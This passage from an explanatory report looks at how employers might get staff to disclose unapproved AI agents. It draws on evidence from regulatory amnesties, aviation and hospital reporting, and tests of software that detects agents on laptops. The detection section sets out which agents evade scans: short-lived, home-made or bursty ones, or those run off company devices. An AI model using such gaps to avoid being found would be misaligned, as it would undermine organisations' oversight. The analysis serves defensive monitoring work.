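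A company would make the equivalent mistake if it stopped scanning any team that had registered an agent. The claims department could then register the tool that drafts its letters and run its other agents without being scanned.

### Whether those who confess improve

If registering an agent is a sign that people have become more careful, their employer has less reason to watch them. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether self-reporting was such a sign among facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had reported themselves with non-reporting facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They followed the matched sample, almost 20,000 facilities in all, for up to five years after the disclosure.

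The study measured performance by the number of accidental toxic releases, such as those from a ruptured tank. After facilities self-reported, this number fell by 20% compared with the matched group, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year from an average of 1.7. Inspections of these facilities fell by 17%. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) also found that facilities that disclosed complied better with the rules, and concluded that these facilities had earned the lighter scrutiny.

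In the 2008 draft, accidental releases fell by 23% at facilities that already had clean records. At those with a recent citation, they fell by 7%, too little to distinguish from chance. Inspectors seemed to distinguish between the two groups, cutting visits to the clean one by 23% but not detectably reducing visits to the other. Stafford found the reverse under the hazardous waste rules, where facilities with poor records got the larger reduction. The studies cover different laws, and Stafford looked only one year ahead, so each finding may hold for the inspectors it covers.

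Matching facilities on their recorded characteristics doesn't account for why some chose to disclose violations. A plant that has just hired a careful manager may report an old violation and also maintain its tanks better, in which case the improvement is due to the manager rather than the policy. The facilities also report their own accidental releases, so the measure depends partly on their honesty.

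It is safest to treat a voluntary report of agent use as a good sign only when the person was already careful. An analyst with a clean record who promptly registers an agent may need only a light check. Someone who registers a third agent after two incidents hasn't shown that anything has changed.

Regulators disagree about how to interpret self-reporting. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a facility that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere. An employee deciding whether to disclose unsanctioned AI use can't know in advance which view a manager will take.

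### Hidden bank accounts

Offshore tax evasion provides the best evidence on how many people come forward because of an amnesty and how many because of the search that accompanies it. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them to the government every year. For a long time, those who didn't were unlikely to be caught, because banks in tax havens kept customers' names secret.

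In 2008 a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS revealed that it had helped Americans evade tax. The US government demanded details of 52,000 customers, and in 2009 the bank agreed to hand over 4,450 names. Neither side disclosed how the names were chosen. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened an amnesty from March to October 2009. People who came forward before they were under investigation escaped prosecution, but had to pay six years of back taxes with interest, a further 20% of the unpaid tax, and 20% of the value of the assets they had hidden.

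These terms were expensive. Outside the amnesty, the penalty for deliberately failing to report a large account was half its balance for each violation. Based on that penalty alone, coming forward made sense for someone who had missed one year only if they thought they had at least a 40% chance of being caught. For someone who had missed five years, the threshold was 8%. The amnesty was therefore most attractive to people who had been hiding money for a long time.

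In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019) used confidential tax records to count the US residents who reported a foreign account for the first time. About 40,000 did so in each year from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did in 2009. The researchers attribute the extra 50,000 to the crackdown and estimate that these people's accounts held about $100 billion.

| How people came forward in 2009 | Number |
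|---|---|
| Through the formal amnesty | About 15,000 |
| Quietly, by starting to file the normal form | About 35,000 |
| All disclosures attributed to the crackdown | About 50,000 |

People in the second row paid none of the amnesty's penalties, but the IRS could still prosecute them if it found out about earlier years. Most of them began to follow the rule as if the account were new, without correcting their past reports.

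Fear of being caught seems to have influenced which route people chose. About 45% of people in the amnesty had a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10% of those who came forward quietly. Accounts in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown hadn't targeted, made up more than 10% of the quiet disclosures and almost none of those in the amnesty. People with larger accounts were also more likely to choose the amnesty.

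The estimate of 50,000 assumes that 2009 would have looked like 2008 without the crackdown, which is a strong assumption during a financial crisis, but Johannesen and colleagues have good evidence for it. Americans living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to hold foreign accounts, showed little change. Among US residents, first reports of accounts in tax havens rose by 200%, and first reports of other foreign accounts rose by 65%. People who first reported an account outside the amnesty also declared about 63% more investment income the next year than a comparison group, and most of the extra interest and dividends didn't come from American banks.

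Some of the 35,000 had paid their taxes and hadn't heard of the form until the publicity in 2009. The IRS told them to file it without joining the amnesty. Some owners of undeclared agents have likewise broken no other rule and didn't know they had to report them. They need a form for reporting their agents more than they need an amnesty.

The study can't separate the effect of the amnesty from that of the threat, because the government introduced both at once. It doesn't show that 35,000 people would have come forward without the amnesty, or that 15,000 would have if UBS had disclosed nothing. It does show that the number of people who accept an amnesty can be far lower than the number who change their behavior. An employer that announces a scan and an amnesty together might receive 15 confessions and 35 new register entries that don't mention past use.

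Those quiet entries would be valuable because the company could start supervising the agents, but it still would not know what the agents had done before. The insurance analyst's agent, for example, had copied customer records for months. So there is a case for letting people register an agent without saying when they started using it, and asking about the past only if the agent can access sensitive data.

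Even this response left most of the money hidden, because the $100 billion was only about a tenth of what American households were thought to hold offshore. Other research that Johannesen and colleagues cite shows some owners moving their money to havens that didn't cooperate, or adding anonymous shell companies. An employee who hears that the company will scan its laptops can likewise move the agent to a home computer.

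### Whether amnesties encourage the next violation

Langenmayr (2017) found some evidence from the same American program that tax amnesties encourage cheating. According to Johannesen and colleagues, she compared American deposits in offshore centers with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other deposits used to estimate what would have happened without the amnesty. American deposits rose relative to this estimate in 2009, which she took as a sign that the program had increased evasion.

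That can be true even though 50,000 people came forward, because some people may have begun hiding money while others stopped. But the evidence is indirect. A deposit in a tax haven isn't necessarily hidden from the tax authority, and the amnesty coincided with the UBS case and the financial crisis, either of which could have led people to move money. Johannesen and colleagues call the existing evidence on the whole wave of enforcement "scant and indirect".

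The IRS opened further amnesties in 2011 and 2012, so people who expected another chance were right. Each time, it raised the main penalty but eased the terms for minor cases, which meant that people with large accounts paid more if they waited. This is one way to repeat an amnesty without rewarding delay. By 2014 the programs had brought in about 45,000 disclosures and $6.5 billion in back taxes and penalties.

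Chinese tax offices routinely make a similar offer. Cui (2020) describes "self-inspections", in which officials order taxpayers to check their own accounts and charge no penalty on any extra tax they report. Officials back the order by making audits much more likely than normal. The practice spread across China in the 1990s without a legal basis. Unlike an ordinary amnesty, it requires everyone to respond, so responding doesn't make a taxpayer look guilty.

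### Cartels in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the main weakness of this field evidence because researchers decide who gets which rules. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni and colleagues (2012) had participants play competing sellers who could agree to keep prices high and also report the agreement to an authority. Fines alone made participants form fewer cartels, but prices rose in the cartels they did form, partly because participants used reporting to punish partners who undercut them.

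When those who reported could escape the fine, participants formed even fewer cartels, but the surviving ones were more stable. When the authority paid a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. The participants risked small sums in a game, so the effects wouldn't be the same size in real companies. But chance differences between groups are much less likely to explain these results than those of the field studies.

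Leniency for cartels works largely by making members afraid that another member will report first. An analyst who runs an agent alone has no partner to fear, but if a team shares an agent, an employer could in principle offer immunity to whichever member reports it first. That would probably reveal some agents, but it would also turn colleagues against each other, and Schilke and Reimann found that people lose the most trust when somebody else exposes their AI use. A joint declaration by the team would avoid both problems.

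### From regulator to employer

Most of these regulators were dealing with companies or wealthy taxpayers, who could pay a lawyer to tell them what an offer was worth, while an employee usually has to guess. The EPA and the IRS also don't decide the pay or promotions of the people who disclose to them. When the insurance analyst reports an agent, the person who hears about it may write the analyst's next performance review. A promise not to discipline anyone doesn't cover a lukewarm review, and the analyst could never prove that the agent was the reason for it.

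Owners of offshore accounts also got to keep them, because a foreign account is legal once its owner declares it and pays the tax. The analyst may have to give up the agent. For both reasons, an employer probably needs to offer better terms than the IRS did to get a comparable response.

Employers have some advantages over regulators. They own the laptops and the accounts, so they can search nearly all of them every month, while environmental inspectors reached 3% of facilities in a year. They can also approve a useful agent immediately. But they can't reach hardware and accounts that belong to the employee, much as the IRS couldn't reach accounts in the Cayman Islands in 2009.

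In this evidence, the bankers who sent messages from their own phones most resemble the analyst, but the SEC's leniency went to their employer. Qatalyst paid nothing after disciplining its staff. A company in a regulated industry that promises its employees an amnesty may later want to punish someone, because that is an easy way to show a regulator it took violations seriously. The company should resolve this conflict before it promises an amnesty, and it should tell employees whether their names could appear in a report to a regulator.

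## What confidential reporting catches in aviation and hospitals

Pilots and nurses who report their own mistakes usually keep working for an employer that could discipline them. That makes them more like the insurance analyst than the companies that earned lower penalties from regulators. Patients' charts, unlike regulators' records, also let reviewers count the harm that occurred and check how much of it staff had reported. In two American studies that did this, staff had reported 14% and 1% of the harm.

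### Reporting to NASA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975, after a crash investigation showed how little people in aviation shared what they knew, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that writes their rules and penalizes those who break them, so within months the FAA arranged for NASA, which can't punish pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules of the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

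A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form that includes a strip with their name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to ask further questions. It then date-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. It says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

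The FAA may still hear about the mistake from an air traffic controller. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
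- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

The words "should have known" are worth copying because, if a deadline runs only from the day someone discovers a problem, they can postpone the deadline by not looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico worried about this behavior.

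The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. AOPA says pilots often file a report to qualify for the waiver of penalties. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, since filing puts little burden on the pilot and protects against a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

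These numbers don't show what share of mistakes pilots report, because nobody knows how many they make. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an aviation safety encyclopedia, warns against treating the number of reports as a statistic. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

An employer that copied these terms exactly would exclude the insurance analyst, who set up the agent on purpose. It also wouldn't learn whose agent it was, which is the information it most needs in order to supervise the agent. The FAA, by contrast, can learn that a runway sign confuses pilots without knowing which pilot reported it. A channel like NASA's would suit other purposes, such as learning why staff avoid the approval process or hearing about an agent's near misses.

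### Crew reports and flight data

Airlines also run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, which are closer to what an employer would need. A crew member reports to the airline, and a committee reviews the report. The committee normally includes the airline, the employees' union and the FAA, and it decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what should happen next, such as extra training. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA doesn't seek a penalty, and the airline normally agrees not to use the report for discipline. The protection doesn't cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. These reports also feed into NASA's own system (NASA, 2021).

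Many airlines pair the reports with automatic flight-data monitoring. Equipment on the aircraft records speed, height, engine settings and much else, and software flags events such as an approach that was too fast. The data show what the aircraft did, but often not why. A controller may have asked the crew to keep their speed up, for example, or the crew may have misread an instrument. According to the encyclopedia article, many monitoring programs therefore give crews an incentive to add a written report when a flight may have triggered an alert.

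The airline restricts who can find out which crew was flying. Usually a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and ask them what happened. Federal rules bar the FAA from using data from an approved program to penalize the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Whether the airline itself can discipline a pilot over the data depends largely on its agreement with the union. The FAA is still extending such protections. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, October 2026) describes a new order that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups.

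An employer could use a similar arrangement when a scan finds an analyst's unsanctioned agent. Someone outside the analyst's chain of command would ask what the agent does, and the manager would learn the analyst's name only if the agent fell into a category the employer had announced beforehand. This would give the analyst a reason to answer fully after the scan, though it wouldn't make them come forward before it. Pilots' protection also depends on agreements that a union can enforce, which many office workers don't have.

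### How much harm hospital staff report

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), measured what voluntary reporting misses. HHS OIG took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and doctors examined the suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event.

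All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system. Their replies covered 293 events, of which the systems had captured 40, or about 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the request came two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost reports or preferred not to hand them over.

Staff reported even less at three large hospitals with well-established safety programs. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm among the same 795 patients at these hospitals. Reviewers found 354 harmful events by searching each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigating each one. A method based on the hospitals' discharge codes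 found 35 events, and voluntary reports identified four.

The institute that developed the trigger method paid for part of the study, and all of the researchers had ties to it. But even if the method had found only half as many events, voluntary reports would still account for about 2% of the total. At one of the hospitals, a review of everything known about the patients showed that the trigger method had identified 95% of those who were harmed, and voluntary reports had identified none.

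The search was also incomplete. The three counts add up to 393, the total for all methods combined, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. In the first case, the chart reviewers missed all four events that staff reported, which would affect any estimate of how many events both methods missed. Charts also omit some harm, and researchers who watch care directly find more of it.

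Hospital managers still value the reports, which help explain why an event happened but usually need follow-up questions. In interviews, administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event told HHS OIG that reports from people who were there gave more detail about the circumstances and possible causes than other methods did. However, 22 of the 34 said that underreporting made their measurements of harm inaccurate, and 16 said that reports often needed further investigation to be useful. Of the 19 complete reports that HHS OIG examined, only 10 covered what had contributed to the event.

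Staff found 16 of the 40 reported events through routine checks, such as inspecting a patient's skin, and noticed the other 24 during ordinary care. A company could likewise ask staff to complete a short checklist about their automated tools every few months, which might reveal agents they would not otherwise have thought to mention.

### Harm that staff didn't think to report

HHS OIG asked the hospitals why each of the other 253 events had gone unreported. Administrators thought staff probably hadn't seen 62% of all events as reportable. Another 25% were of a type staff usually reported but hadn't this time, perhaps because they were short of time or assumed a colleague would do it. If staff had reported every event in this second group, the hospitals would have captured 38% of all events. By this account, even a fully effective promise of immunity would have left most events unreported.

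These explanations come from administrators, who may prefer to think that their staff were confused than that they were afraid. HHS OIG didn't ask the nurses and doctors themselves. But the reporting rates for different kinds of harm support the administrators' view:

| Type of harm | Events in the sample | Events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Delirium or other mental change related to medication | 29 | 7 |
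| Early-stage or unstaged pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Low blood sugar related to medication | 17 | 2 |
| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas excess fluid can build up over hours while everyone follows the doctor's orders. Administrators also said that staff tended to associate reports with errors, so they didn't file one when the harm was a known side effect or occurred without an obvious mistake. Fear of blame alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a nurse could also expect blame for a fall.

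The insurance analyst's agent became risky much as excess fluid does. Installing it was a single event, but the analyst stopped checking its replies gradually over a month, so no particular day would have seemed like the day to tell someone. A rule requiring staff to report any unapproved AI agent would miss this change, but a question like "Does anything send messages from your account without you reading them first?" might catch it.

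Administrators at the 34 hospitals wanted staff to report all harm, but none of the hospitals had a list of events that staff had to report. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies create one. More than a decade later, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025) was still asking the agencies to agree on what counts as harm.

That follow-up examined harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had captured 94 of these (35%) in their systems and missed 49%. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%.

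The new figure is much higher than 14%, but it includes events found by "other surveillance systems" as well as incident reports. Hospitals most often flagged the captured events through record reviews (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Much of the increase may therefore come from better searching, and the figures don't show whether staff became more willing to report.

The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff didn't consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. They couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget, and only 8% were events staff said their systems should have captured.

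Confusion about the rules also affected what hospitals told the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported only five of them. One hospital didn't report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, although it developed more than three days after admission. A company could have the same problem if the security team knows about an agent that handles medical data but doesn't realize the privacy team needs to know too.

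Failure to recognize harm doesn't explain all the missing reports, though. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 report which found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital. Staff are unlikely to have overlooked so many falls this serious. Even when everyone knows what happened, an organization may need an independent source, such as hospital records, to find out how much went unreported.

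### When more reports are good news

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists separately filled in a survey about how their unit worked.

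The recorded error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and was higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly. The correlation between the error rate and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson concluded that the rate reflected both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them.

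She tested this by separating the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that chart reviewers also found, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If units with good managers had simply made more mistakes, the two correlations should have been similar. But with only eight units, the gap could easily be due to chance.

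Another researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, visited the units, interviewed staff, and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". In more open units, managers often discussed their own mistakes with staff, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. A department head could do something similar by registering an agent and describing what went wrong with it, though Edmondson's study can't show whether the managers' behavior caused the openness.

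Edmondson's finding makes any count of reports hard to interpret. Some researchers treat fewer reported errors as a sign of safer care, as Vogus and Sutcliffe did in *The Safety Organizing Scale* when they tested a measure of safety culture. If she is right, a hospital that rewards units for low numbers may be rewarding the ones where people are afraid to report errors. An employer would make the same mistake if it ranked departments by how few agents they had registered.

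An independent search can help show whether a register has grown because people are more open or because they are using more agents. Suppose the claims department has 10 agents on the register in spring and 30 in autumn. In spring, a scan that doesn't use the register finds 20 agents, five of them registered. If the autumn scan finds 20 agents and 15 are registered, people have probably become more open. If it finds 60 and 15 are registered, the registered share is still one in four, and the department is probably just using more agents. The comparison works only if the scan is equally good at finding agents both times, and it gives little information about agents the scan can't detect.

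### Mistakes and tools people want to keep

A pilot who reports straying from the assigned altitude may be embarrassed but doesn't give anything up, since there is nothing to gain from repeating the mistake. The analyst who discloses an agent may lose a tool that saves hours every week. In the earlier formula, this loss (V) is close to zero for most mistakes but may be the largest term for an agent. Reporting rates for mistakes may therefore overestimate the share of people who would disclose an agent, at least among those who know they have one.

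Pilots are less open when they have something to lose. They must regularly satisfy a medical examiner that they are fit to fly. Darragh (2026), in the opinion piece *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why*, argues that they conceal health problems from the examiner because they have learned from the system that honesty could end their careers. The piece doesn't measure how common this is, but lawmakers evidently take the problem seriously. In late September 2026, the US Senate unanimously passed two bills to modernize how the FAA handles mental health and medications.

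NASA's waiver wouldn't help a pilot with depression who fears losing permission to fly, because that loss isn't a penalty for breaking a rule. Similarly, an amnesty that covers only discipline doesn't address the analyst's worry about losing the agent. An employer could reduce that worry by publishing, before it asks anyone to disclose, which kinds of agent it will normally let people keep and what changes it will require to the others.

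## What software can find when it searches for agents

In the American hospital studies, reviewers who searched patients' charts found far more harm than staff had reported. They could do this because nurses and doctors record a patient's care whether or not anything goes wrong. A company that searches for AI agents may not do as well, because nobody has to keep such records on an agent. The search depends on the traces the agent leaves, and some agents leave very few.

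### Where agents leave traces

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a Windows laptop into layers. The table simplifies their scheme and adds a last row for records held outside the laptop.

| Where the software looks | What it reads | Agents it shows well | Agents it shows poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Program names, publishers, browser and editor extensions | Commercial products | Home-made scripts |
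| Running processes | Programs running now, and what each has started | Any agent at work during the scan | Idle or short-lived agents |
| Network connections | Which program is connected to which model service | Agents that use well-known services | Agents whose model runs on the laptop |
| Configuration files | Settings, connectors, the presence of access keys | Products, even when switched off | Simple scripts |
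| Execution history | Windows' own records of recently used programs | Products used in recent weeks | Home-made scripts |
| Accounts and payments | App permissions, access tokens, subscriptions | Agents connected to company email, chat or files | Free tools, and agents that use a person's own login |

Commercial agents are much easier to find than home-made ones. On Canale and Soulis's test workstation, the coding agent Claude Code left evidence in every layer they examined. A short Python script that behaved the same way left only two traces, a connection to a model service and a command line it had opened. Both disappear when the script stops, leaving only a record that somebody ran Python.

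A company can also monitor connections on its own network instead of on each laptop. It learns that something contacted a model service but not which program did, so an unapproved script looks the same as an approved application that uses the same service. The company also misses most traffic from laptops connected to other networks. Microsoft's network discovery product compares traffic with a list of more than 31,000 applications and can't find one that isn't on the list.

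The insurance analyst's agent runs on a small computer at home, so a scan of company laptops would not find it. But it reads company email and a company database, and the company can search those accounts. Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, recommends reviewing the permissions and tokens that connect outside apps to email, chat and documents. Balilti works for Token Security, which sells software for this. If the analyst connected the agent by clicking "Allow", the email system records the app and what it may read. If the agent uses the analyst's own login, its activity appears under the analyst's name and is harder to pick out.

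Such searches also find AI that nobody thought of as new software. Adebayo (2026) reports in *Shadow AI is already inside your company* that first scans often find it in browser extensions, meeting tools and links between apps. Payment records also show subscriptions and bills for model use, but not tools that are free or that employees pay for themselves.

### Why an agent can look like an ordinary script

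Security software often recognizes unknown malware by what it does, and it could look for agents the same way. But a search for any program that keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands on the laptop would also flag a lot of ordinary software. When a programmer installs a software package, for example, the installer downloads files and runs commands to set them up.

Canale and Soulis use what they call behavioral twins to explain the problem. One script keeps contacting a model service and running commands. Its twin is identical except that it contacts a public index of software packages instead. The twin isn't an agent, because no model is involved, but it starts the same programs and opens the same kind of connection at the same intervals. A detector that relies on behavior alone must give the same answer for both, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm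 about the twin.

Their own detector therefore also checks which service a program connects to. Its catalog has 39 AI tools and 184 entries for the addresses of model services and related sites. It flags a program as a probable agent when the program is connected to a model and has also started a command line or something similar. A chat program usually meets only the first condition, and a package installer only the second.

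Canale and Soulis's argument applies to simple descriptions of behavior, such as which programs start which others. A more sophisticated detector might use timing, since models send their answers in a stream of small pieces and agents often act as soon as an answer ends. Canale and Soulis didn't test such a detector. They cite research that identified agents from encrypted traffic fairly accurately. But this requires recording the traffic, and similar methods can reveal what a conversation is about, so a company that only wants to know which tools its staff use would collect far more than it needs.

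### How well one detector worked

Canale and Soulis tested their detector on a single Windows laptop in November 2026. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted a real model service with an invalid key and repeatedly ran a harmless command. They added three AI components that weren't agents, such as a connector running by itself, and nine harmless workloads: three behavioral twins, five ordinary programming tasks, and one case that had fooled an earlier version of the detector.

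They ran the full set five times and counted an agent as found if the detector reported it in most of the runs. They also tried three simpler methods, one that matched product names and two that applied rules based only on behavior. In the table, precision is the share of a method's alarms that were agents, and recall is the share of agents it found. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Agents found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
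|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0 (0 to 0.26) |
| Behavior of scripting programs | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.91) | 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95) |
| Behavior of any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 (0.42 to 0.92) | 0.83 (0.52 to 0.98) |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.00) | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.00) |

Searching for product names found nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product. Both behavior rules falsely flagged all three twins and a package installation. The broader rule also flagged the workstation's code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop. Canale and Soulis's detector found all three AI components as well as the agents. When they repeated the tests with administrator rights, the detector found 11 of the 12 agents, for a recall of 0.92 (0.62 to 1.00).

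Canale and Soulis say the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They had corrected the detector after seeing it fail on five of these tests, so those five no longer show how it handles unfamiliar cases. They scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when its traces were fresh. They also counted an agent as found even if the detector reported only that a program was communicating with a model. The intervals overlap too much to rank the methods.

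The precision figures also depend on which harmless workloads the researchers chose. Without the three twins, the first behavior rule would have scored 0.90 instead of 0.69. In a company, ordinary scripts greatly outnumber agents, so even a low error rate can make a large share of a detector's reports wrong. If a company has 40 undeclared agents and 4,000 other scripts, a detector that finds every agent but wrongly flags 1% of the other scripts raises 40 false alarms, and half of its reports are wrong. Nine workloads without a false alarm are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, or even 30%.

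### Scanning at the right moment

A scan shows only what is happening at one moment, so it can miss agents that work in bursts, as many do. One of the 12 synthetic agents contacted its model every ten seconds, closed the connection after five seconds, and ran one brief command each time. The detector found it in three of the five ordinary runs and in none of the five with administrator rights. The difference came from timing rather than the extra rights. The scans and the agent both followed regular schedules, so every run checked at almost the same point in the agent's cycle.

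To remove this effect, Canale and Soulis ran the agent for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The detector found it in 15 scans, or 38% (interval 23% to 54%). Only four of those scans also detected it running a command. The other 11 showed that a program was communicating with a model, but not that it was doing anything else.

Repeated scans improve the odds. If an agent like this is busy during all eight hourly scans in a working day, and each scan has an independent 38% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. If it is busy for only five minutes in each hour, the chance falls to about 22%. This calculation can fail when an agent runs on a regular schedule. If the script that copies the analyst's customer records every night ran on a company laptop, it could fall between two scans every time, so varying the scan times would help.

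Repeating a scan helps less with agents that a scan can rarely identify. For some model services, the detector can recognize a connection only during its first few minutes, so an hourly scan usually misses an agent that has kept the same connection open longer. Software that continuously records which programs start and what they connect to would catch more of these agents, but it would also record far more about what employees do. Canale and Soulis discuss this option but didn't test it.

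Canale and Soulis also ran three tests of known weak spots, including an agent that worked for just five seconds, and their detector missed the agents in all three. A laptop scan misses agents that run entirely in the cloud or on personal devices, and it often misses short-lived or home-made ones. It can also miss new products. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed their catalog, so at the time of the tests only the detector's general rules could find it.

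A scan also gives the company little information about the agents it finds. For one of the home-made agents, the detector identified the user and the file's location, and reported that Python was communicating with a model and running a command line. The detector is designed not to read prompts or documents, so the company would still have to ask what the agent was for.

### Why tools seen are not agents in use

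Canale and Soulis want to run a field study to measure how common undeclared agents are. For now, most counts come from sellers of discovery software, who searched their customers' systems. Those customers may not be typical, since some probably bought the software because they suspected a problem. The sellers also count different things.

In January 2026, Token Security reported that employees at 22% of its customer organizations were using Clawdbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw (Tarre, 2026, *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*). The figure doesn't show how many employees used it at each organization, but Business of Tech (2026) presented the figure as nearly a quarter of all employees. Suppose there were 100 customers with 1,000 employees each, and three people used Clawdbot at each of 22 customers. Then 66 of 100,000 employees would be using it, or less than 0.1%.

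Reco, another security company, counts tools, and its 2026 report found that only 20% of the AI tools at 62 large companies had approval, according to Lagonsin's *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (2026). SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026) explains that these tools include browser extensions and connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents access to software and data. A connector may be part of an agent, but it isn't one by itself.

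Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) also advertises a figure of 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-sized firms. Lagonsin's description of the method mentions data only from large companies, so it is unclear where the figure comes from. One person may have several tools, so the figure also doesn't mean that 41% of employees use them. Reco made this mistake when discussing its 2025 report, equating 269 tools per 1,000 employees with 27% of the workforce. That report treated a tool as abandoned only after 60 days without activity, so a tool an employee tried once could remain in the count for two months.

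CrowdStrike (2026) reported the largest count, with more than 1,800 different AI applications and nearly 160 million copies of them on its customers' devices. It didn't say how many were unapproved or in use. Its newer inventory covers both running and dormant agents, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The figure closest to a measure of coverage comes from an advertisement, CrowdStrike's *Shadow AI Visibility Service*. One customer had counted 150 agents, and CrowdStrike found more than 500. If those included all 150, the customer had known about less than 30% of the agents CrowdStrike found. But this was one customer in a sales pitch, some of the agents may have been dormant, and CrowdStrike could have missed others.

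Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) says that most security programs see roughly a third of their organization's AI. Snyk searched about 1.39 million collections of computer code, found roughly three times as many AI components of all kinds as models, and assumed that security teams know about only the models. Canale and Soulis cite the one-third figure as evidence that most unapproved AI goes unfound, but it doesn't measure how much unapproved AI security teams find.

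Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), an earlier analysis, is closer to the subject because it examined programmers' working setups. It found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP connector and 43% used two or more AI coding tools. Some of the setups belonged to early adopters of a Snyk product, and the analysis doesn't show which tools employers had approved.

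Some counts come from surveys rather than scans. Microsoft says that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents, based on a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals. These professionals may know their own companies well, but they can't report agents they haven't found.

A count also depends on the period it covers. In LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), 18% of employees used AI tools every week, 30% every month, and 48% over the longest period it examined. On Canale and Soulis's test workstation, the detector correctly reported eight AI tools, but only three were running, and three were leftover files from uninstalled programs. With administrator rights, it also found two background services that run whether or not anyone uses the applications they belong to.

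A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees shows how much these counts can differ. Its one approved agent is installed on 300 laptops, and 120 people used it this month. Ten other employees have each installed a different unapproved agent, and two of them still use theirs. One more employee uses a home-made agent that the scan doesn't find.

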